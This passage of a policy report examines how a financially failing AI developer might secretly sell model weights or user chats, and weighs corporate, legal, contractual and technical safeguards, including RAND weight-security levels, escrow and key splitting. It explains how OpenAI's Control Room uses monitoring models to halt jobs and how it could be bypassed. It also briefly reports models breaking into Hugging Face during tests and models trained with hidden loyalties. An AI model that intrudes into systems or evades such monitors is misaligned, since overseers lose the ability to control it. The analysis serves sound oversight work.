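| Hosted access for refused buyers | Days to weeks | An executive and sales staff | Low, but leaves records | Future use only | Proposed at the spyware maker NSO |
| Selling weights secretly | Weeks | Two or three | Very low | No | Not known |
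| Trading | Uncertain, and may lose money | A few | Low | No | MedSec's deal is a lawful near-parallel |
| Intrusion | Weeks | One or two | Low at first | No | Only by models during tests |
| Covert persuasion | Months, if ever | A few | Low if subtle | Partly | Grok's altered answers, with no known profit |
| Hidden loyalty | Years, unless a sponsor pays | A small training team | Very low | Only once someone finds it | Only in research models |
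| Using public dependence | Days to months | Top executives | High | Slowly, as customers switch | In other industries |

### When only weeks of cash remain

Advertising cannot save the company with $12 million and six weeks left. Character.AI took 13 months to add $2 million to its monthly advertising revenue, and this company loses $8 million a month. Covert persuasion and hidden loyalties bring in money even more slowly, unless an outside sponsor pays for them in advance.

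A developer that is running out of money can quickly sell something it already has, such as a copy of its users' chats, a prepaid contract for unrestricted access or a set of weights. These sales are hard to notice, and nobody can reverse a sale of chats or weights. An assessor should therefore look for different things as a company weakens. When the company has a year of money left, the main risks are shorter tests, weaker safeguards and harmful product designs, most of which leave some trace in the product or in staff records. In the final weeks, a single unexplained export of data may matter more than all of these.

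Staff losses make the quick sales easier. By the time Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 66 of its 86 employees had gone to Disney and 18 remained (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Eighteen people would struggle to build a new advertising business while running an app for millions, but two of them could copy a database, and fewer colleagues would be around to see it.

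A buyer in a quick secret sale will offer less because it knows that the company is desperate. It also cannot go to court if the weights are incomplete or the seller has promised them to somebody else. A respectable buyer would usually do better to wait for the bankruptcy auction, where it could get the same assets cheaply and with a clear legal title. Buyers who prefer a secret sale are likely to be those that a judge or government would turn away.

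Secretly selling a copy of the weights would do little to save a frontier developer, because its bills are far larger than the proceeds would be. But an insider who has given up on the company could sell a copy for personal gain, and $5 million would be a fortune to that person however much money the company had left.

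## Binding the company while it is still solvent

A developer with two years of cash can accept limits that it would refuse with six weeks left. It can sign an agreement with a state official, give a lender the right to forbid certain sales, or let outsiders choose its directors. Such a limit is useful only if the people who can waive it would enforce it even if the company would collapse as a result. Many of the industry's best-known promises fail that test because the company that made them can change them itself.

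### Public benefit status

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it lets them decide how to balance the two. They can defend refusing to sell a model to a dangerous buyer as serving the public, but they can also defend the sale by arguing that the company has to survive to serve the public at all. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that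 the status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. Shareholders can normally give the status up with a majority of their votes.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would gain nothing from a desperate sale and should be better guardians than founders or investors. A single special share lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees, including Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

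The trustees' main power, however, is slow to use. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so to stop a sale they would have to hear about it, dismiss directors and appoint new ones before the deal closed. The trust's original design gave the trustees advance notice of some major actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), but managers could argue that selling one copy of a model was not major enough to require notice.

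A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe." *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, objects that shareholders might even be able to abolish the trust. The prospectus gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters through another special share, and Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to override the trust.

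Both groups would have strong reasons to do so if the company were about to collapse. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens their financial motive but not their wish to save the company. The trust's best protection may be that a shareholder vote at a listed company takes weeks and attracts attention, so founders could hardly use one to clear the way for a secret sale.

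The voting majority held by Anthropic's founders lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the group that holds it. Character.AI lost its founders to Google two years before it failed. If most of Anthropic's founders left in a similar deal, the trust would become the most powerful body in the company after 90 days, but a developer with six weeks of cash could fail before then.

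### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to a revised plan only after OpenAI had made a series of promises. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

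- The Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them.
- The operating company needs the Foundation's written approval for "any sale of material assets".
- On safety and security issues, the operating company's directors must "consider only the Mission", and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
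- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's trust because the Foundation can refuse a sale directly and OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without California's written consent. An attorney general would not profit from a sale but might still relent to save a large employer. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and contributes more than a billion dollars a year to California's economy.

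However, most of the powers belong to the Foundation, and its board can give up the shares that carry them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the operating company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. If OpenAI collapsed, the Foundation would lose most of that value. Even a director who must consider only the mission could conclude that it depends on OpenAI's survival.

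The wording also leaves gaps. California must be told about a change of control but not about a sale of assets, so the Foundation could approve a sale of weights without telling the state. If OpenAI sold a single copy, it would still have the model, so its lawyers could argue that it had not sold material assets. It is unclear whether a private sale is a "release" that the safety committee can halt, and OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue.

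Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models and met no resistance. But OpenAI had plenty of money at the time, so the delays did not threaten its survival.

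The board's decision to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 was a harder test. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision (Fortune, 2026). The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but standing by the decision would have left the company with almost no staff. An investor offering a rescue could put similar pressure on the Foundation by threatening to withdraw unless it approved a risky deal.

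Some boards do hold out. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. When the brand announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever. The promise to protect the mission had outlasted the sale and cost Unilever money, but Unilever got around it the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

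### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual promise. If a rival that shares its values and takes safety seriously gets near AGI ahead of OpenAI, the company will drop out of the race and help that rival instead. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise remains in OpenAI's charter, but the company gives it less prominence. Euronews (2026) reported that new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named those principles as the guide to its work. The charter was still on OpenAI's website that month with the promise intact, and the California memorandum requires the operating company to publish it. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm its commitment and explain how it would carry it out.

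OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, so it can avoid the promise without formally withdrawing it. Its written aims have also changed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company eventually dropped the word "safely". Changing the mission in the operating company's charter of incorporation now requires 21 days' notice to California.

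OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival does not take effect when OpenAI runs out of money, although joining such a rival could be one of the safer ways for it to fail. Lenders would probably object if OpenAI gave its research away, because they would want the rival to pay for it.

### Safety frameworks

The large developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond to finding them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary (Nolan, Fortune, July 2026).

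The summer of 2026 showed that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on who interprets it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside experts said that the models appeared to have reached the highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they had. In August it said that its Astra model might have reached that level, slowed some training and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had still not written the safeguards for that level into the framework. OpenAI gave up some time and money, but it chose when the pause would end. A company close to bankruptcy would find it much harder to choose a long pause.

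Several frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to drop an earlier promise to pause, and Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own.

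A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's refusal to sell it may cost that company a lot of money and protect nobody. But if a failing developer sold dangerous access to stay in business, healthier companies could use the clauses to cite that sale as grounds for loosening their own rules. This would resemble the economic model in which the most reckless firm determines how careful everyone is.

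None of these frameworks has a rule for what happens to the safeguards if the developer becomes insolvent or sells its weights. Adding one would be a very small burden on a healthy company, which could promise, for example, to keep its safety staff until it had sold or deleted its dangerous models.

### What the law requires, and of whom

A company cannot repeal a law, so laws are harder to escape than voluntary promises. The main laws cover planning and disclosure, and none bans a developer from selling its weights.

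| | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, assess the risks of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
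| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents |

The EU code is one voluntary way for a provider to show that it complies with the binding duties in the AI Act. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

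SB 53 is the most interesting of these laws because it requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. That should help against an engineer who takes a copy, but it is less useful when the chief executive approves the transfer, since the developer decides what is authorised.

The law also makes a company's framework enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found the new framework weaker. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop development at the highest risk level, mostly covers models released to outsiders, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. If OpenAI violates it,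 SB 53 penalties are up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI expects to burn every 12 minutes in 2026.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The company with six weeks of cash could relax its rules, make a sale and spend most of the money before it had to disclose the change.

Falling revenue can remove some of a developer's legal duties. SB 53 does not require a framework from a developer whose revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year, however dangerous its models are. Character.AI's revenue never came close to that threshold.

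Whether the duties pass to a buyer depends on what the buyer acquires. If it buys the company's shares, the company is still the same legal person and keeps its duties. If it buys only the weights, SB 53 probably does not cover it, because the law defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A buyer that trains the model further might meet that definition. A buyer that offers the model to the public in the EU under its own name would probably count as a provider under EU law, but one that uses it privately outside the EU would not.

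The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have imposed a developer's duties on anyone who bought a model's full intellectual property rights. The governor signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's SB 53. A similar clause would be a simple improvement to SB 53, although it would not cover a buyer of a single copy if the seller kept the rights.

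### Conditions in loans, investments and cloud contracts

A contract can cover what these laws leave out, and it can give someone outside the company a right of refusal. The best time to ask for such a contract is when the developer wants money or computing power.

Lenders already use most of the necessary tools. A loan agreement can forbid the borrower from selling important assets without consent, require monthly accounts and set a minimum cash balance. Investors in private companies can often veto a sale of the whole business, and they could extend that veto to any transfer of model weights or user conversations. A cloud provider could make the same limits a condition of service. Amazon and Google would need a contract to impose these limits on Anthropic because, as Lichtenberg explains, their shares carry almost no votes.

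Some contracts also include step-in rights, which let a lender or customer take over a project when the company running it gets into trouble. Lenders to toll roads and power stations commonly have them. For an AI developer, a narrow version would be safer than a complete takeover. It could let an outsider freeze exports of model weights and chats while managers kept running the rest of the company.

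These rights have to take effect before the company files for bankruptcy. Once a company files in the US, the law generally stops creditors from seizing control of its property and overrides many contract terms that depend on its insolvency, so a right that begins only on the day of filing may be worthless.

### A trigger tied to runway

The following clause is an illustration, not a tested contract. The "safety trustee" in it is an outside person or organisation that the developer appoints while it is still financially healthy. The trustee owns no part of the developer, has lent it nothing and receives its fees in advance.

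> Runway means unrestricted cash divided by the average monthly net cash outflow expected over the next year, including every large payment due in that time. New funding counts only once somebody has a binding duty to pay it. When runway falls below twelve months, the company must give the safety trustee confidential notice within five working days, update its calculation every month, and list every copy of its most capable models and everyone who can export them. Below six months, the company may not sell, license, pledge or move model weights, or export user conversations, without the trustee's written approval, except for transfers on a list agreed in advance. If the company misses a notice or gives a false one, the six-month limits apply at once, whatever the runway. No lender, investor or director may waive these terms, and any change needs the consent of both the trustee and the state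 attorney general.

The 12-month threshold matches the one-year horizon for financial distress. It will also catch many healthy start-ups, which often let their cash fall below a year's spending before they raise more. The notice therefore has to be confidential and place little burden on the company. Six months gives the trustee time to learn how the company works before the most dangerous weeks. The list of permitted transfers is necessary because developers routinely copy weights between data centres, and a trustee could not approve every copy.

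The last term is modeled on OpenAI's memorandum with California, which neither side can end alone. That memorandum also requires the Foundation to pay for experts the attorney general hires to review a major transaction. A trustee would need similar help to tell a routine transfer from a disguised sale.

### How the trigger could fail

Managers control the figures used to calculate runway. Suppose a company has $28 million and a net outflow of $5 million a month. Its runway is 5.6 months, so it needs approval to move its weights. If it persuades suppliers to wait for $1 million of each month's bills, the outflow falls to $4 million and the runway rises to seven months. The six-month limits then no longer apply, even though the company is no richer. It could also take an expensive short-term loan just before the calculation, or forecast a jump in sales. The clause could count overdue bills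 as cash already spent and ignore revenue growth above the recent trend, and an auditor could check the result. Managers would still look for other ways around the clause.

A threshold can encourage recklessness. A manager whose runway is just above it has a reason to release a model early for quick revenue, or to make a questionable sale while no approval is needed. Requiring approval for sales of dangerous weights at all times would remove this incentive. Financially healthy developers would resist, because they license their models to large partners and would not want an outsider delaying those deals. A permanent rule limited to the most dangerous models seems the better compromise.

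Lenders are unlikely to enforce safety terms just to protect safety. When a company breaks a covenant, its lender commonly waives the breach in exchange for a fee, a higher interest rate or more collateral. A lender may even favour a harmful sale that would repay its loan, much as NSO's creditors reportedly pressed for new customers after the blacklisting. Lenders can still help detect trouble because they want accurate cash figures, but someone with no claim on the proceeds of a sale should decide what happens to the model weights.

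The trustee may give in as well. Managers could present a sale on Friday and say that without it the company will miss payroll on Monday, leaving nobody to guard the models. A trustee with no money to offer would then have to choose between the sale and a disorderly collapse. A reserve large enough to pay the security staff for a few months would make refusal much more realistic.

Early notice of financial trouble can also cause the company to fail, if word gets out and suppliers demand payment in advance. A company with $60 million and a net outflow of $5 million a month has a year of runway. If it had to pay three months of an $8 million monthly bill in advance, it would spend $24 million at once and have a little over seven months left. Keeping the notice confidential reduces this danger, but a listed company may have to tell all its investors about serious financial trouble. Managers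 who fear a leak also have more reason to falsify the figures. It would help if other lenders and suppliers agreed beforehand not to treat the notice as grounds for demanding their money.

Even a perfectly drafted clause has no effect unless people who know what is happening act on it. If two employees secretly sell a copy of the weights, the trustee can sue the company for breach of contract, but the company may have no money to pay damages, and the buyer will still have the weights.

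## Controlling access to the weights, including by escrow

A promise not to sell weights is more reliable if something physically prevents the sale. Developers already restrict who can access their weights, to keep out hackers and stop employees from taking a copy, but a chief executive can change the permissions or tell the security team that a transfer is authorised.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the most detailed public guide to protecting weights and is based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It describes five levels of security. Level one should stop amateurs, and level three is the first that should stop a disgruntled employee or a major criminal group. Level five is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable governments, and RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. RAND wrote its recommendations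 for AI companies to carry out themselves, with the company as the defender. Many of the recommendations would also restrain the company's own leaders if an outsider controlled part of the system.

### Restricting copies inside the company

The first step is to list every copy of the weights, because nobody can guard a copy they don't know about. RAND warned that researchers may copy weights to another server just to use them. At security level two, it recommends that companies either prevent untracked copies or regularly search for them, and at level three, that they keep weights in a few centrally managed places. The list should also cover backups, snapshots from earlier in training and copies at business partners. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model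 weights*. An executive could leave a copy off the list, so the cloud provider should separately report how much storage the company uses and where.

Separation of duties means that the person who approves a transfer does not also carry it out or keep the records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access only while they need it and having a dedicated team continuously supervise who has access and how they use it. This team could catch an engineer who copies files at night, but if it reports to the chief executive, it may ignore a transfer that the chief executive ordered. It would be safer if the head of security reported to a board committee and executives could not dismiss the head of security without that committee's consent.

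RAND's third security level requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve every full copy of the weights. This works well against a lone thief but less well when all the approvers owe their jobs to the person asking, so at least one approver should come from outside the company. Level four adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the software that controls access. An outside approver could use that time to ask why the company wants the change.

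Logs of who did what can't stop someone from selling the weights, but they can show a board or court who did it. RAND wants companies to store logs in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones, and at level four to enforce this in hardware. A company can still switch its logging off, or lose the records when it stops paying for storage. If it sends a live copy to an outsider, a sudden gap in the entries would alert the outsider to a possible problem.

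The limits on copying are RAND's most concrete proposals. At level three, at most 20 people could copy the weights. Another interface would let researchers run their own code on the model but allow very little data out. At 400 kilobytes an hour, for example, extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests that a company could give researchers a gigabyte of output a month each, on no more than about 50 accounts. An executive who controlled all 50 would still need 20 months to extract a terabyte. Compressing the weights would shorten these times, so RAND advises a wide safety margin. An executive might also raise the limit, so level four builds it into the equipment, for instance with cables that carry little data. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt ordinary research.

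Some of these measures are already in use. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. However, its security standard at the time explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, and few insiders are better placed than an executive to get around such controls.

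### OpenAI's central stop switch

Limits on copying don't prevent executives from misusing a model on the company's own computers. To prevent that, someone has to monitor internal use and be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that could help with stopping it. According to OpenAI, the system tracks the work models do across the company's research computers, including training, testing and data processing, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

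*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the work. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The 35-second delay comes from temporarily storing earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while the public service has separate shutdown procedures.

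OpenAI built Control Room to stop models that misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also focuses on misbehaving models, and describes isolating them during research and closely monitoring how they behave when staff use them. If management ordered the misuse, it could exempt a job from the checks or remove them altogether. Giving an outside trustee a stop button would help, especially if the trustee also learned of every exemption. Control Room could not stop a copy running on somebody else's computers, because that copy would not need its permission to run.

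Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it requires roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Suppose the company with $12 million and six weeks left spends $3 million a month on computing that it monitors this way. Switching off the monitoring would save about $600,000 a month and add less than four days to its runway. This would hardly help the company survive, but a manager looking for cuts might still do it.

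### What layoffs and departures do

RAND's third security level calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. Character.AI had 86 employees before most of them left for Disney, so a team of 24 would have been more than a quarter of the company. The 18 who remained would have been too few even if all of them had worked on security. Small developers can meet RAND's standard only if they share or hire security staff, and a failing one may not be able to pay for them.

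| Measure | What layoffs and departures do to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | People who remember old copies leave | Complete and check the list before announcing cuts |
| Separation of duties | One person takes over several roles | Give a vacant role to an outsider |
| Approval by several people | Too few approvers remain, so managers reduce the number required | Name outside substitutes in advance |
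| Logs | They keep recording, but nobody reads them | Send a live copy to someone who will |
| Limits on copying | Hardware limits survive, but former staff may keep their permissions | Make permissions expire unless someone renews them |
| Monitoring of internal use | Alerts go unanswered | Pause a job automatically if nobody responds |

The most useful controls in a shrinking company are those that block access when people stop maintaining them, as Control Room does. But a missed renewal could also interrupt a service that customers need, so managers will want a way to override the block. While the company is still healthy, they should have to agree on who can use that override.

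Colleagues are also a safeguard, because they may notice worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department report which found that in almost 40% of convictions for taking an employer's data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Layoffs remove many of the colleagues who might notice it and can leave the rest with a grievance.

None of these controls stops know-how from leaving the company. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. A former engineer who remembers how the company trained its model could help a buyer improve or adapt the weights, even without having taken a copy.

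### Two kinds of escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. In continuity escrow, a supplier deposits a copy of its software so that customers can keep using it if the supplier fails. Escrow agents have done this with business software for decades, and some now offer the service for AI models. A hospital whose booking system depends on a small developer's model has good reason to ask for it. US bankruptcy law protects many customers' rights under agreements like this.

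Custody escrow is meant to prevent the release of the weights. Outsiders hold the weights, or the keys to them, so that the developer cannot use or sell the weights on its own.

A contract that protects customers' access to a model can make its weights harder to secure. If a developer has promised each of 40 customers a complete copy of its model if it becomes insolvent, its insolvency could create 40 new copies, each as easy to duplicate as the original, just as the company loses the staff who could keep track of them. A custody agreement that locked all copies at the first sign of insolvency would prevent this, but a hospital booking system that relies on the model might stop working overnight.

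The hospital's needs should usually come first when a model's weights pose little danger. If the weights are dangerous, the escrow agent could have a hosting company run the model for existing customers for, say, six months, without giving any customer the weights. The contract also needs to state which agreement takes priority, because otherwise the hospital and the keyholders could each sue the escrow agent for obeying the other.

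### A key in five parts

The usual way to protect a stored file is to encrypt it, which makes it unreadable without a secret number called a key. Anyone who has the key can open the file, so a custody arrangement has to divide the key among several people. The computer scientist Adi Shamir published a standard way to do this in 1979.

A toy example uses the secret number 7 and the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

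The five keyholders each receive one of the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. Two points are not enough, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this type that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that keeps two keyholders from learning anything about the secret.

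Suppose any three of the five parts can unlock the weights, and the developer holds two, while its cloud provider, an auditor and a public body hold one each. The developer needs only one outsider to agree, so it can pick whichever is easiest to persuade. The three outsiders can also unlock the weights without the developer if they all agree. This would be useful if the managers had disappeared, but it would also let the outsiders take the model for themselves.

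Other ways of sharing the key change this balance. The last column of the table assumes that each outsider independently has a 10% chance of giving in to a request it should refuse.

| Who holds the parts | Parts needed | Outsiders the developer must persuade | Can outsiders act without it? | Chance that the developer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 2, outsiders 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes, all three together | 27% |
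| Developer 2, outsiders 3 | 4 | 2 | No | 2.8% |
| Developer 1, outsiders 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes, any three | 5.2% |

The third arrangement looks best for a company that may collapse, because the developer needs two outsiders and the weights remain accessible if its managers vanish. The percentages are probably too optimistic for all three designs, because the outsiders' decisions would not be independent. A threat to close on Monday would put pressure on all of them at once.

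Layoffs complicate this scheme too. A departing employee may keep a copy of one of the developer's parts of the key, which would still work. To make that part useless, the keyholders would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy every copy encrypted with the old one. They would have to do the same after any ordinary unlocking, because the computer that combines the parts will have held the whole key.

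A working precedent outside AI comes from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. It has a backup of a key that helps prove website addresses are genuine, and has split the means of recovering it among seven people from around the world, any five of whom can together restore the key. That backup is rarely needed, though, whereas an AI developer uses its most valuable weights all day.

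### Copies that are already running

The five-part key protects a stored copy of the weights, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that server may be able to copy them. The scheme therefore suits backups, retired models and models that the developer considers too dangerous to release. A contract could require a developer to put these under the scheme once its runway fell below a set level.

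Confidential computing might extend the protection to running models. A sealed section of the chip holds the key, decrypts the weights, and runs only software approved in advance. If keyholders had to approve any change to that software, the developer could serve customers without being able to read its own weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for weight security, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for full commercial use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described using such hardware for shared control of a model as hypothetical.

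Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, also proposed dividing the weights among several parties so that nobody could run the model alone. They tested how much training it would take to replace a missing part. This depended more on which part was missing than on its size, and replacing a part was harder in models trained by trial and error on games than in models trained to label images. The developer is the party most likely to succeed in replacing a missing part, because it has the training data and knows the methods, but a shortage of money for computing would slow it down.

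*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a newer method that withholds only a few weights. It finds weights that the model depends on heavily, changes them until the model becomes useless, and keeps the correct values as a key. An escrow agent could store this key much more cheaply than the whole model. But the developer had those values before it locked the model, so somebody would have to confirm that it had kept no copy of them.

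Measures to keep a developer from accessing its own weights are still mostly proposals. Access limits, two-person approval, central monitoring and continuity escrow for software are already in use. Splitting a key into five parts relies on old and reliable mathematics, but doing this for a frontier developer would need contracts and keyholders that have not been tested.

### Who should hold the keys

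| Possible keyholder | Why it could do the job | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Has the engineers and can notice large transfers | May be owed money, own shares or sell a rival model |
| Auditor | Knows the company's records | The company usually pays its fees |
| Public body | Has no claim on the proceeds of a sale | May want the model for its own military or intelligence work |
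| Lender | Watches the company's cash closely | Gains from the highest bid, whoever makes it |
| Major customer | Knows what a shutdown would disrupt | Wants its own copy |
| Rival developer | Can judge how dangerous the model is | Benefits if the company fails or the weights become available |
| Nonprofit trustee | Can have a single duty, to prevent misuse | May depend on one donor and lack technical staff |

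The cloud provider is the weak point in the original example. If the developer owes it $30 million and a questionable buyer offers $40 million for the weights, the provider has a strong reason to supply the third part. A contract could let the provider confirm where copies are without giving it a vote on sales. The auditor and the nonprofit trustee should receive several years' fees in advance so that a company in trouble can't pressure them by paying late.

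A public body is the hardest keyholder to buy off, but it is hard to hold to account. If a government agency believed that a failing company's model would help national security, it could use its part of the key to get the weights, and the public might never find out. Giving a part to a nonprofit that can publish its objections would reduce this risk. Like the safety trustee, keyholders would need technical advice to recognise a disguised sale.

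### Deleting the weights or keeping them

Deleting a dangerous model ends the risk from it if no other copy exists, but it also destroys what may be the company's most valuable asset. Directors of an insolvent company who deleted a model on their own initiative could expect creditors to sue, so it is safer to agree on the conditions for deletion beforehand. Courts can also order a company to destroy a model.

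Some models are worth keeping. Investigators may need the weights to find out whether someone trained a hidden loyalty into a model or whether the model caused an accident. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists, partly because users value old models and researchers can still learn from them. That promise is of limited use if the company fails, though Anthropic has said it will try to preserve the weights after that too.

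Preserving the weights requires someone to pay for storage and guard the keys for years. A locked copy usually loses value over time, so keyholders could set a date, perhaps two years ahead, to decide whether to delete it, keep it or let researchers study it. A model with an unusual and dangerous skill might need to stay locked for much longer.

The five-part key makes it possible to delete an encrypted model without finding every copy of the file. If the three outsiders destroy their parts, the developer's two are not enough to open any copy locked with that key. This works only if there is no other way to recover the key, which is a rule in RAND's fifth level. Accidentally losing any three of the five parts would also delete the model. Copies made before the company encrypted the weights would remain usable in either case.

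### Showing that no other copy exists

A weights file does not record whether other copies exist, so a buyer or regulator who wants assurance that there are none has to check where the weights have been since training finished. The strongest evidence would be physical limits on how fast data could leave. If every copy had always sat behind a connection that let out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, at most 288 megabytes could have left in a 30-day month, a tiny fraction of a terabyte. Few developers will have worked under limits this tight from the start, and the limits would not cover an authorised copy held by a partner.

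Otherwise, an investigator has to combine weaker evidence. The investigator can check the cloud provider's records of large transfers against the company's approvals, and storage bills may reveal a server missing from the inventory. Everyone who could make a full copy of the weights can sign a sworn statement about what they did. If RAND's limit of 20 people applied, the investigator could interview them all. Anyone who lied in a statement could be prosecuted, which might deter a founder whose company has no money left to pay fines.

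Even a thorough investigation can show only that another copy of the weights is unlikely to exist. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. A court or regulator should be wary of any certificate that all copies are gone, and should ask what would have happened to the evidence if someone had taken a copy.

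### Models that refuse their own developer

Another proposal is to train models to refuse unlawful orders, including those from the company that built them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents in *Law-Following AI*, defining agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that serve their owners regardless of the law. In an article for Lawfare, a legal publication, they propose that agents in high-stakes government work should have to refuse to break a core set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law.

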